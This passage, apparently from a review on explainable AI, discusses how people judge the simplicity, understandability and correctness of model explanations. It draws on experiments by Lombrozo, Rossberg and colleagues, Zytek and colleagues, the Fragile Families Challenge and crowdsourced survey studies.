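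Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to detect than the class. They call this necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. "Necessary" seems too strong, because several weak clues can identify a bathroom better than any one of them can, and a network may represent a concept in a way that a linear classifier misses. A concept's low score is still a good reason to doubt an explanation that uses it. Saying that the network predicted "bathroom" because it saw a toilet implies that it detected the toilet, and the regression provides no evidence of that.

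An explanation can also depend on which labelled photographs are used to produce it, which is another reason for caution. With one collection, the explanation for "corn field" listed field, plant and sky among its top concepts. With another, the list for the same model included a tire and a dog. Dogs appear in 12% of the second collection and 0.5% of the first. A better test, as Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest, would be to generate versions of an image with and without the concept and see whether the prediction changes. Until someone does that, it is safer to say only that the concept tends to occur with the prediction.

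The same problem takes a different form in a concept bottleneck model. The model uses its concept scores to make the prediction, so they are part of the reason for it. But if the network computes a score from other clues, as it can when part of a bird is hidden, the concept's name misdescribes what the network detected.

### How much extra probability a second cause needs

People may want short explanations because they take less effort to read. They may also think shorter explanations are more likely to be true. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested the second possibility on students, using made-up diseases.

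In the first of four experiments, the students read about Treda, an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms. A second causes only the soreness and a third only the spots. Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation, and 96% chose the single disease over the combination of the other two. Many of them said that having one disease was more likely than having two. That is reasonable if the diseases are about equally common and the student knows nothing else about them, because having two at once should then be rarer.

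In the second experiment, Lombrozo told students how many aliens had each disease, so they no longer had to guess how common the diseases were. The experiment had eight versions, with 144 students divided among them. In the most extreme version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 67% of aliens have both of the others and 7% have the single disease, a ratio of 10 to 1. Even so, 39% of students preferred the single disease.

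Across the eight versions, the students behaved roughly as if the simpler explanation started with an advantage of 4 to 1:

odds of choosing one disease ≈ 4 × P(one disease) / P(the other two together)

When two diseases were twice as likely as one, the formula gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of one disease, or 67%, which is the share of students who chose it. At 10 to 1, the formula gives 29%, somewhat less than the 39% observed. The estimate of 4 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). It also depends on the assumption that a group without a bias would divide in proportion to the probabilities. If every student instead picked the likelier explanation, none would choose one disease when two were twice as likely.

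When asked, 69% of the students could calculate a joint probability. Those who could were hardly more likely than the others to choose two diseases, so the students' mistake was not due to an inability to calculate.

In the third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens testing positive or negative, instead of reading totals. When the odds were 10 to 1 against the single disease, 41% chose it. Lombrozo then asked how common each disease was. In the version where having two diseases was twice as likely as having the single one, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among the others. The true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo argues that choosing the single disease inflated students' estimates of its frequency, because the gap appeared only in the two versions where it was clearly the less likely explanation. Their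 estimates for the other two diseases did not differ significantly from other students', so they weren't simply bad at judging frequencies.

The fourth experiment shows that this preference is easily weakened. In the second experiment, 61% of students chose a single disease even though two diseases were one and a half times as likely. Only 17% did when Lombrozo added a sentence saying how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation without adding that sentence had much less effect, and 46% still chose one disease. Students seem to have used simplicity as a substitute for a probability they hadn't been given. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) similarly suggest that people may use simplicity as a cue when probabilities are uncertain.

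Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants were shown how correct each explanation was, and nearly all still rejected the most correct one. This is compatible with Lombrozo's result because the choices were different. Lombrozo's students had to decide which of two explanations was true, and each extra disease was one more claim that could be false. The explanations of a scene model didn't compete in this way, since they described the same model in more or less detail. A person who picks 16 concepts may know that 64 would be more correct but not want to read them. Showing how correct each explanation is should therefore remove a preference for simplicity that comes from judging which explanation is true, but not one that comes from wanting less to read.

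### When people prefer more detail

*Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews several other experiments in which people preferred the more complex explanation. In one, Zemla and colleagues collected real explanations from a website about how things work, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, and Wikipedia. People gave higher ratings to explanations with more causal mechanisms and to longer ones. Blom and colleagues attribute this to people wanting enough causes to make the event seem inevitable.

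Lim and Oppenheimer described events with either one relevant detail or three. People were more satisfied with more complex explanations in both cases, and the increase was larger for events described with three details. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people preferred detailed explanations even when the details were irrelevant to the event. If people give higher ratings for irrelevant detail, a high rating for a long explanation doesn't show that they used the information in it.

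Johnson and colleagues propose that people judge a simpler explanation more probable to begin with, but judge a more complex one more likely to produce the evidence, since several causes have more chances to bring about an effect. The second judgment has more influence on which explanation people prefer when causes produce their effects only some of the time. The diseases in Lombrozo's work always produced their symptoms, so an extra disease didn't make the symptoms any more likely.

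The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects are arranged. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They preferred the simple one most strongly when choosing between one cause and two for two independent effects, as in Lombrozo's experiments. The preference was modest when they chose between one cause and two jointly sufficient causes for a single effect, and in a third arrangement they preferred the complex explanation. So the factor of 4 applies to a particular puzzle, not to explanations in general.

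Researchers also measure complexity in different ways. *Causal Structure and Probability Information* counts only the causes that are themselves unexplained, as does *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, an earlier set of four experiments. By that measure, adding the steps through which one disease produces its symptoms makes an explanation longer but no more complex. Zemla and colleagues counted mechanisms, which would include those steps. A person could consistently prefer explanations with few unexplained causes and many intermediate steps.

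Blom and colleagues tested explanations from a reasoning program that detects events such as illegal fishing. Three rules shorten the explanations, each by removing one type of information, but leave enough for a reader to reach the conclusion. The participants, 123 people from Mechanical Turk and five industry experts, judged explanations about maritime patrols and weather. They generally preferred the more complex versions, but wanted the program to leave out low-level logical steps. They also rated explanations lower when they spelled out common sense or unnecessary background. The experts didn't need the background, while other people's preferences varied. Blom and colleagues conclude that the type of information matters more than the amount.

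### Few, general or familiar

A scene explanation is simple when it has only eight concepts, while a bird explanation that mentions only "shape" is simple because that concept is general and familiar. These two kinds of simplicity often occur together, but they have different drawbacks.

Removing a concept loses only the information that the remaining concepts don't provide. In the invented example of eight bird species, crown colour always matches nape colour, so leaving out the crown costs nothing. Making a concept more general merges some of its values, which can never add information about the species:

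I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here g is the rule for merging the values of X. An explanation that described the four nape colours only as "dark" or "light", with two colours in each group, would give 1 bit of information instead of 2. Using a more familiar name for the same thing, such as "back of the neck" for "nape", loses no information.

The bird questionnaire didn't separate general concepts from familiar ones. It also didn't limit the number of attributes, so it can't show that people want only a few. Lombrozo's experiments isolate the effect of number much better, because all three diseases were equally unfamiliar. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the number of concepts, but each longer list added different concepts, so familiarity and ease of recognition may have changed too.

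Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied length and familiarity separately. They wrote sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Some versions had more lines or longer ones, some repeated the same conditions more often, and some defined new concepts by naming a combination of conditions that the rules could reuse. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, and to say whether a changed condition would affect it. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions in all three tasks, for both food and medicine. Defining a concept shortens the rules that use it but gives the reader another idea to remember, so word count is a poor measure of difficulty.

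In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) tested the number of features in an explanation separately from how general those features were. People chose between explanations that differed in several ways at once, including whether they listed three features or six and whether the features were specific or general. For example, an explanation of an online advertisement could name the individual websites a person had visited or only categories of website. People tolerated the longer explanations, and they preferred general features for advertisements but specific ones for loan decisions. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this difference because they expected people to think more concretely about a decision once they had taken a step such as applying for a loan. Privacy might also matter, since people may not want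 to see a list of the exact websites they have visited.

These findings are about preferences, and people may not prefer the most useful level of detail. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports an experiment that measured understanding instead. The researchers collected concepts from crowd workers and used coarser or finer ones to explain classification models. People estimated a model's predictions best when the explanation balanced the two. Very coarse concepts presumably fit too many outputs, as "shape" does for birds, while very fine ones are harder to relate to the outcome. Finer descriptions also tend to need more concepts, so a middle level may help partly because the list is shorter.

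A system can offer explanations at different levels. The survey describes studies in which people benefited from seeing a simplified explanation before the details. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) presents a method that lets the user choose the level. For a single unit in a network that identifies birds, the method can produce one explanation from shapes, colours and species and another from parts of the bird. The second can reveal concepts that a single explanation of limited length would leave out.

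## Rating and comparing features in customer and health data

When a model uses tabular data, readers have only a feature's name and value to go on. If they are told that a model predicted a man was a smoker because of his "Gtp", they can't look at a picture to see what that means, as they could with a bird's nape. If developers knew which columns their readers understood, they could take this into account before training a model.

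In October 2025, Rossberg and colleagues first posted the Feature Understandability Scale, a questionnaire for rating how understandable features are. A year later, they used its scores to choose features for two models, then asked people to compare the resulting explanations with ones that used the most important features.

### Building the questionnaire

Rossberg and colleagues took statements from earlier questionnaires about explanations, reworded them to apply to single features, and added others based on research into what users want to know. Twenty-eight statements remained after a review by six experts, two focus groups with a total of five members of the public, and a pilot study with 89 people.

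In August 2025, 1,440 Prolific participants from English-speaking countries rated their agreement with each of these statements from 1 to 5. Each person did this for three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol, debt and university degree.

Rossberg and colleagues used half of the participants to shorten the list. They applied factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. This produced two short forms, one with eight statements for numerical features and one with nine for categorical features.

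Both forms have two groups of statements, the first about the feature and its measurement. In this group, the numerical form includes "I know what this feature measures" and a statement about whether the reader can tell a high value from a low one. The categorical form instead has statements about the categories, such as whether the reader understands all the possible values. The second group has the same three statements in both forms: the feature should be used to predict the outcome, it is important for the outcome, and its influence is fair.

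Rossberg and colleagues checked this structure on the other half of the participants. For numerical features, the correlations predicted by the two-group version differed from the observed ones by about 0.03 on average, compared with 0.19 for a version that put all the statements in one group. One other measure of fit was 0.092 for the numerical form, above its usual limit of 0.08. They attribute this to the small size of the model and the type of data.

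These checks show that people's answers follow a consistent pattern, but the answers measure only how well people think they understand a feature, which confidence can inflate. When participants said they knew what total cholesterol measures, Rossberg and colleagues did not ask them to explain it. They also did not question the same people twice, so it is unknown how stable an individual's answers are.

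### Understanding a feature and approving of it

A feature's score is its average rating, so the three statements about the outcome can change it considerably. Suppose someone understands a numerical feature perfectly and gives 5 to all five statements about its meaning, but thinks it is unrelated to the outcome and gives 1 to the other three. The average is (5 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 3.5. Someone who is neutral about the meaning of another feature but fully approves of its use would give it (5 × 3 + 3 × 5) / 8 = 3.75, so the second feature scores higher even though it is understood less well.

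Rossberg and colleagues' definition of understanding includes seeing why a model would use a feature, but the three statements measure something closer to approval. A person may see why a lender would use postcodes to predict repayment and still think it unfair. In a focus group, one participant suggested asking whether a feature was fair and might introduce bias. Rossberg and colleagues left this out because they decided it was not a matter of understanding, yet the final version includes a statement about fairness.

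Mixing the two groups of statements may explain some odd scores. In an early trial of the scale, "hearing (left)" scored worst in a set of health data, and "Partner", which records whether a customer has a partner, scored worst in a set of customer data. Rossberg and colleagues suggest that people were unsure how the features were measured. That is plausible for hearing but less plausible for "Partner", where people may have seen no reason why living with someone would affect their choice of telephone company. Separate averages for the two groups of statements would show which explanation is right.

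### Choosing five features from nineteen or twenty-four

The main test of the scale is an experiment from autumn 2026, reported in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026). It used two public datasets. One describes 7,043 telephone and internet customers with 19 features, and the model predicts who will leave the company. The other describes 55,692 people with 24 features, mostly physical measurements and blood tests, and the model predicts who smokes.

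People on Prolific first rated how understandable the features were. Each person rated about half the features of one dataset, which gave about 30 ratings per feature. Average scores ranged from 3.52 to 4.52 for the customer data and from 2.94 to 4.00 for the health data, so even the least understandable health feature scored close to the middle of the scale. The features may have been fairly easy to understand, or people may have overstated what they knew.

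The second step was to rank the features by recursive feature elimination. This method trains a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It then drops the feature that contributed least to the forest's predictions, trains again on the rest, and repeats. The ranking measures how useful each feature is to a random forest for predicting the true label, so it is a proxy for informativeness and not a measurement in bits.

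Rossberg and colleagues then plotted the features' importance and cut the list at the "elbow", where the curve bends and further features matter much less. This left nine customer features and eight health features. From these, they kept the five with the highest understandability scores. For comparison, they trained a second model on the five most important features, regardless of understandability.

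The position of the elbow determines how much the ratings can influence the result. The ratings would change nothing if only five features were kept, and importance would no longer matter if all of them were. With nine features kept, the two sets of five must share at least one feature, and with eight kept, at least two. The sets actually shared two customer features and three health features.

| Data and rule for choosing | Five features | Balanced accuracy | Average understandability |
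|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, most important | tenure, online backup, online security, tech support, contract | 75.35% | 3.96 |
| Customers, understandable | internet service, total charges, monthly charges, tech support, contract | 75.25% | 4.16 |
| Health, most important | Gtp, serum creatinine, height, gender, haemoglobin | 75.40% | 3.54 |
| Health, understandable | age, weight, height, gender, haemoglobin | 75.54% | 3.79 |

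In the health data, age and weight replaced Gtp (a liver enzyme) and serum creatinine (a substance doctors use to check the kidneys). Average understandability, rated from 1 to 5, rose by 0.25 points in the health data and 0.20 points in the customer data. These gains are about 6% and 5% of the scale's range, but over 20% of the gap between the best and worst features in the health data and about 20% in the customer data. Only two health features changed, so the replacements scored about 0.6 points higher than the originals on average. The three customer replacements gained about 0.3 points each on average.

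### Why accuracy hardly changed

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of smokers and the share of non-smokers that the model classifies correctly. The swaps changed it by at most 0.14 percentage points. The largest change in any measure was a drop from 82% to 80% in the share of departing customers that the model found.

Redundancy probably explains much of this in the customer data. The understandable set leaves out "tenure", which is how long someone has been a customer, but it includes both monthly and total charges. Dividing total charges by monthly charges gives a rough estimate of tenure, so the model could recover most of the information lost without it. For example, one explanation in the experiment mentions monthly charges of 96.05 and total charges of 1,740.70, which suggests that the person had been a customer for about 18 months.

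The health models' results suggest a different reason. Both models found about 95% of the smokers but, given their balanced accuracy, must also have labelled about 44% of the non-smokers as smokers. A rule that labelled most men as smokers could produce this pattern if few women in the data smoked. Both feature sets include gender, along with height and haemoglobin, which also differ between men and women. Rossberg and colleagues don't report how well gender predicts smoking on its own, so this is a guess. If it is right, age and weight added little to one model and Gtp and creatinine added little to the other, so the equal accuracy doesn't show that the two pairs are equally informative.

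Using only five features made the health models less accurate, but choosing understandable ones didn't reduce accuracy further. Random forests with all 24 features had an average balanced accuracy of 83.1%, even though Rossberg and colleagues hadn't tuned them, while neither set of five reached 76%. In the customer data, the forests with all the features did no better than the small models.

An earlier trial by the same team supports the idea that many small feature sets do about equally well. In *Improving Explanations* (April 2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues used the same two datasets but took the ten most important features instead of looking for an elbow, then kept the five most understandable. They trained a single decision tree and a random forest on each set. Accuracy fell slightly in three of the four comparisons and rose slightly in the other. The largest fall was 1.5 percentage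 points, for the decision tree on customer data.

In the April trial, the five most important health features were gender, age and three blood measurements. In the later experiment, which used the same data and outcome, they were gender, height and three blood measurements. Across the two studies, four different sets of five health features all gave a balanced accuracy between 75.4% and 76.1%. A different ranking method can therefore select different "most informative" features that work just as well. When several sets perform almost equally well, a developer can choose the one that is easiest to understand.

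That freedom may not exist elsewhere, because both datasets contain many overlapping features, and two examples can't show how often this happens. The April scores were also rough, because each feature had only about 14 ratings. Of the 163 people who began the survey, 54 remained after Rossberg and colleagues removed incomplete and very fast responses. No readers judged the explanations in that trial.

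### Separate ratings and paired choices

For the later experiment, Rossberg and colleagues wrote explanations of ten predictions from each model. They used SHAP to find which features had raised or lowered the predicted probability of the outcome, and put the results into a fixed template. A typical explanation was that a customer would probably leave because they had a month-to-month contract, fibre-optic internet, no technical support and above-average monthly charges, although their below-average total charges made this less likely.

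One group of 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on ten statements, for a total score between 10 and 50. For the customer data, the understandable explanations scored 1.03 points higher on average (95% CI −0.45 to 2.51). For the health data, they scored 0.08 points higher (95% CI −0.80 to 0.97). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Rossberg and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. That could be true of the customer data, but the interval for the health data is narrow, so an advantage of more than one point on a scale that spans 40 points is unlikely. The ten statements also covered more than understanding. One was about whether the explanation was interesting, and another was about whether it gave the reader confidence in the model's predictions. Replacing Gtp with age might make an explanation clearer without making it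 more interesting or increasing that confidence.

A second group of 60 people saw the two explanations of the same case side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features in 185 of 300 customer pairs (62%) and 200 of 300 health pairs (67%). Because each person made several choices, Rossberg and colleagues also estimated how likely a typical participant was to choose that version. The estimates were 64.5% for customers (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%) and about 71.5% for health (59% to 81%), both clearly above the 50% expected by chance.

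The health explanations had almost no advantage in separate ratings and the larger advantage in paired choices. These results are compatible because someone who rates an explanation alone compares it with their own idea of a good one, which varies a great deal from person to person. In the health data, differences between people accounted for 80% of the variation that the type of explanation left unexplained. Two explanations shown side by side differ in only a couple of features, so even a small advantage is easy to see. If everyone noticed the same slight improvement, 100% would choose the same version. The percentages measure how consistently people favoured one version, not how much better they understood it.

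Some people still chose the version with Gtp and creatinine, and in two of the ten health cases it was slightly more popular. Rossberg and colleagues speculate that some readers like technical terms in a medical explanation because such terms make the model seem competent.

### What people did not have to give up

The paired choices show that ratings of single features can help predict which whole explanation people will say they understand better. This is useful because one group can rate the features before a developer trains the model, and the ratings can then benefit other readers. The result is fairly modest, though, since we would expect people who find "age" easier to understand than "Gtp" to prefer an explanation that mentions age.

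The choices don't show that people value understanding more than information. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants could see how much correctness they would lose by choosing a shorter explanation of a scene. Here the two models were about equally accurate, so nobody had to accept a worse one to get familiar words, and the question concerned only understanding. To measure that preference, an experiment would need to offer understandable features that lower accuracy by, say, five points, and tell participants about the loss.

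The two explanations in a pair also described different models. Each model used only its own five features, so an explanation that named all five left out no inputs. When Rossberg and colleagues developed the scale, they also considered training the model on every feature and then mentioning only the understandable ones. This would not reduce the model's accuracy, but the explanation would be less faithful because it could omit the features that mattered most. Readers might well rate it just as highly.

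People's reports of their own understanding are uncertain evidence. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with performance on a test. They showed 200 people graphs of data over time, each with a highlighted region that was supposed to show which part a simulated AI had used to classify it. After 20 practice graphs with the answers, participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 more. For some groups, the researchers had shifted the highlighting so it only partly covered the right region.

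Across the groups, self-ratings correlated at most 0.24 with success in predicting the AI. In the two groups with the least accurate highlighting, people predicted the AI little better than chance, yet 40% and 37% said they understood how it worked. With fully accurate highlighting, 59% said they understood it, and the correlations rose to between 0.28 and 0.43.

Rossberg and colleagues' explanations named every feature that their models used, which makes them closer to the fully accurate case, in which self-ratings had some value. But people have few prior beliefs about abstract graphs, whereas nearly everyone has some idea of how age or weight might relate to smoking. A reader might find an explanation based on these features easy because it fits what they already think, even if the model treats age quite differently. Asking readers to predict the model's answer for a new person would test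 this. Rossberg and colleagues recommend measuring objective comprehension in future work.

### Keeping the feature and changing its presentation

Replacing Gtp with age changes the model. Sometimes a developer can instead keep the informative feature and present it better. Whether this works depends on why people don't understand the feature, and a single score doesn't show the reason. The taxonomy by Zytek and colleagues is more useful because it divides "interpretable" into several properties. They based it on their work with child-welfare screeners, teachers of online courses, security analysts, surgeons and satellite operators, most of whom knew their own field well but not machine learning.

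A feature is *readable* if its name contains no codes or abbreviations that the user doesn't know. It is *human-worded* if the explanation phrases it as the user would. Child-welfare screeners could read "the child has siblings: FALSE", but they preferred "the child has no siblings". An *understandable* feature refers to something in the real world that people can reason about, such as age rather than the logarithm of humidity. A *meaningful* feature is one that users have reason to connect with the outcome.

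Other properties concern where a value comes from. A feature is *trackable* if users can trace it to the original data. The satellite operators, for instance, wanted to know which readings were real and which the software had filled in where data was missing. A feature is *simulatable* if users could recalculate it themselves. "Test grade over time" is not simulatable because it could mean a trend or the difference between the latest grade and the average.

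These distinctions suggest different remedies for the features that Rossberg and colleagues used. Most people can't read "Gtp", so its full name and a few words about the liver would help. "Tenure" could become "months as a customer", and "Hearing (left)" may need an explanation of its values. "Partner" is already readable and understandable, so if people rated it badly because they couldn't connect it with leaving a telephone company, only evidence of the connection would help. Rossberg and colleagues suggest showing full names next to abbreviations when collecting ratings. Without them, an abbreviation's low score may reflect the label more than what the feature measures.

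Some of the difficulty also comes from how developers prepare data for a model. Many models can't accept a category such as "contract" directly, so developers turn it into several yes-or-no columns (one-hot encoding). Others work better when every number is on the same standardised scale. Unless someone reverses these steps, the converted values appear in the explanation. In the April trial, one explanation described a customer's contract as "not One year" instead of naming the contract the customer had.

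Another gave a customer's tenure as 6,487.79. The dataset counts tenure in months, so this would be about 540 years. A mistake in converting the standardised value back probably caused the error.

Zytek and colleagues argue that changing features into a form people can use deserves as much attention as preparing them for the model. Some of the changes they suggest keep more information than others.

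| Change | Before | After | Effect on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoin a category | gender is female: TRUE | gender: female | None lost |
| Undo standardising | elevation: 0.784 | elevation: 3,179 metres | None lost |
| Use meaningful ranges | elevation: 3,179 metres | elevation zone: subalpine | Exact height lost |
| Add related counts | physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals | total referrals | Type of abuse lost |
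| Build a broader concept | hours of video watched, homework attempts | participation | Separate values lost |

Changing a feature may make it easier to understand, even if the change loses information. Child-welfare screeners often relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager, which reflect a child's needs better than equal ranges of years would.

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that makes such changes automatically. The model keeps the features it was trained on, and SHAP calculates their contributions. The software then adds up the contributions of the yes-or-no columns that belong to one category and restores the original values of standardised numbers. In the paper's example of house prices in California, an agent sees a median income of $34,231 instead of "1.23", and the name of the neighbourhood instead of separate contributions from latitude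 and longitude. The software can't reverse every step. For example, if a model received only a total, nobody can work out how much each part of the total contributed.

This comparison is cleaner than the one between Gtp and age because both versions explain the same prediction by the same model. Zytek and colleagues asked 94 people to rate the usefulness of explanations about house prices and students' exam results on a scale from 1 to 5. People with little experience of data and none of real estate gave the readable versions an average of 3.06 and the untranslated ones 2.40. People with more experience of data rated the untranslated versions slightly higher, at 3.01 compared with 2.73 for the readable ones.

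In a second study, 20 other people saw both versions side by side. Those with little experience found the readable one more useful in 110 of 120 pairs (92%). The more experienced chose it in 61 of 80, although similarly experienced people had given it lower ratings in the first study. The readable version again did better in paired choices than in separate ratings. For inexperienced people, the alternative was also easy to beat, because it contained values such as "−0.58 bedrooms", which few developers would knowingly show to a customer.

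The written comments are better evidence that translation helped. With untranslated explanations, 21 of the 23 inexperienced people who said what was wrong mentioned difficulty with the features or their values. Seven comments about readable explanations questioned the model itself, compared with only one about untranslated explanations. For example, one person who saw a readable explanation objected that median income had too much influence on the price. A reader has to understand something about how the model works to make that kind of objection.

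Readable names didn't prevent every misunderstanding. Although participants were told in the instructions that each row of the housing data described a block of houses, one estate agent wondered how a home could have 190 bedrooms. Participants who worked in real estate rated the readable explanations only slightly higher, 2.88 compared with 2.72, perhaps because they are used to pricing single houses.

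Translation can also hide a feature's effect. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts whether someone will commit another crime and assigns Black people a higher risk. A developer could put race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". Most readers would understand that name, and the feature's SHAP score could be the exact sum of its parts. But if race raised a person's predicted risk by three points and income lowered it by three, the explanation would show that socioeconomic factors had no effect.

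## Expert and lay choices of variables in a study of families

Rossberg and colleagues asked people which features they understood and used an algorithm to determine which ones were important. In a study of American families, other researchers asked people to judge importance themselves. This tests more directly whether people can pick informative variables when prediction is the stated aim, and whether experts do it better than laypeople.

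### The Fragile Families Challenge

The families belong to a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest based on this study. The organisers gave other researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or taken part in job training. Participants saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. The contest received valid submissions from 160 teams.

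With six variables for every family in the training half, a model can easily fit patterns that are only coincidences. Even if none of the 12,942 variables were related to grades or to one another, the strongest correlation with grades among the 1,165 children whose grades the teams could see would be about 0.12. Some submissions fitted the training families almost perfectly but predicted the held-back families no better than guessing the average. Someone who knows which variables could plausibly matter might prevent such mistakes.

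### Asking people which variables matter

Filippova and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in the Challenge. They surveyed experts and laypeople about how important different variables were to different outcomes. They used the answers in two ways, separately and together: to cut the list of variables before training a model, and as scores given to models.

Cutting the list is simple, since the model never sees the variables that people thought unimportant. A score is gentler. One standard way to use scores is in a regression that penalises every variable it includes, by choosing the weights that minimise

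Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ Σ wₖ |βₖ|

The first sum is the error of the predictions ŷ. In the second, βₖ is the weight of variable k, λ is the overall strength of the penalty, and wₖ scales the penalty for that variable. If people's answers set wₖ to 0.5 for the mother's education and 2 for an obscure question, the obscure question could still enter the model, but it would need a relationship with the outcome four times as strong as the mother's education would.

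Cutting the list of variables made predictions worse, and models with scores did marginally worse than models without them. Filippova and colleagues conclude that human intervention is "not obviously helpful", although they think other ways of using people's knowledge might improve predictions. Claudia Roberts, another participant, let an algorithm propose variables and then kept the ones she expected to predict school performance. She gained very little from this manual step.

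One likely reason is that the data already reflected a great deal of expert judgment. Social scientists had written the questionnaires to cover what they thought mattered to children, so experts who picked from the list of variables were largely repeating a choice their colleagues had made years before. Cutting variables is also risky because if people wrongly remove an informative one, no amount of data can bring it back.

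This result reflects less badly on people's choices than the bird result, where non-experts' selections did worse than random ones. In the study of families, people's judgments had to improve on algorithms that could learn from the full list of variables, which is a much harder test. The overall finding also concerns human input in general, so it doesn't show whether the experts chose better than the laypeople.

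The respondents were judging what matters to families, not explaining what a model had done, so their choices can differ from the model's without being wrong. If income and the mother's education carry much of the same information, a model may use income and not education, but a person can still correctly say that education matters.

### Four variables chosen by an expert

A simple model that Salganik and colleagues built for comparison is better evidence of what an expert can do. It was an ordinary linear or logistic regression on four variables that a domain expert chose. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something closely related to it, measured when the child was nine.

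Salganik and colleagues scored every model by

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A model that does no better than guessing this average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best submissions reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For grades, guessing the average gives a typical error of about 0.65 grade points, and an R² of 0.2 reduces it to about 0.58. The expert's four variables did only slightly worse than the best submissions, and better than many of the others.

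An expert was able to choose four variables that were both informative and easy to understand. It isn't clear how much expertise this took. Most parents would guess that a child's marks at nine help predict their marks at 15. A fair test of this would have laypeople choose four variables too.

The algorithms found similar variables. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2018) describes the entries that came first for three of the outcomes. For some of their models, the team kept the variables with the highest mutual information with the outcome. Their best individual model skipped this step and used all 24,864 columns of the prepared data. It also left out two summary measures of homelessness risk that the team had built from earlier research. Some of its most important features were earlier measurements of things closely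 related to the outcome, like the expert's fourth variable. Even the winning predictions were at most 20% better than guessing the average.

When every method predicts this badly, the choice of variables can't make much visible difference. For each outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the real answers. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* separates the error that comes from the task itself, which no method can remove, from the error that comes from how someone learns from the data. Picking from a fixed list of variables can reduce only the learning error, but asking a new question changes the task and might reduce the error that comes from it.

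Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, report on a later contest in the Netherlands, in which more than 70 models predicted who would have a child within three years. Some models used a survey, and others used official registers covering the whole population. According to *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), the best survey models predicted just slightly better than a regression that used only obvious predictors, namely people's stated intentions to have children and when they expected to have them. Two models performed much worse when the researchers retrained them without the intentions.

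The registers did not record whether people intended to have a child. Predictions from the survey were slightly better than those from the registers, even though the registers allowed training on four million people. Any layperson would correctly pick "Do you intend to have a child?" as the first question. Even with that question, accuracy was modest and fell short of the limit set by chance in conception and pregnancy.

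### Volunteers who wrote the questions

In the family study, people chose from variables that somebody else had thought of. In *Crowdsourcing Predictors of Behavioral Outcomes*, Bongard, Hines and colleagues (2012) had volunteers come up with the variables themselves. Visitors to a website entered an outcome, such as their own body mass index, answered questions that might predict it, and could add questions for later visitors. The site regularly fitted a regression to the answers and showed people their predicted outcome. *Participation and Contribution in Crowdsourced Surveys*, which analyses three such studies, argues for asking non-experts on the grounds that people with diabetes, for instance, may know things about their condition that complement what scientists know.

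Bongard and colleagues started the first site, on household electricity use, with two questions, about the size of the house and the number of children, and volunteers added eight. The three questions most closely related to electricity use all came from volunteers: how many adults lived in the home, whether it had an electric clothes dryer, and whether it had an electric water heater. These three gave an R² of 0.57 for 22 households. Random answers to three questions would give about 0.14 in a group that small, so the volunteers had probably found real predictors, although Bongard and colleagues had dropped the weaker questions after seeing the results.

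One of the three had the wrong sign. Homes with an electric water heater appeared to use over 500 kilowatt-hours less a month, although such heaters use a lot of electricity. Bongard and colleagues suggest that this was due to chance, or that the answer was a proxy for something else, such as owning the home. An explanation that cited the water heater would be easy to read but would confuse most readers.

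The body mass index site ran for just under a week in 2010. Its 64 active users added 56 questions to the one that Bongard and colleagues had supplied.

| Question | R² on its own | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do you think of yourself as overweight? | 0.55 | 43 |
| What percentage of your job involves sitting? | 0.34 | 57 |
| How many nights a week do you eat after midnight? | 0.27 | 67 |
| How many of your parents are obese? | 0.23 | 57 |
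| Do you have a Ph.D.? | 0.17 | 12 |
| How many times a week do you eat fast food? (supplied by the researchers) | 0.05 | 70 |

The volunteers' questions covered most types of cause that obesity researchers study, including diet, exercise, heredity and income. The researchers' own question did badly, but somebody had sabotaged it. A screenshot of the site shows a group of at most ten users averaging 709 fast-food meals a week.

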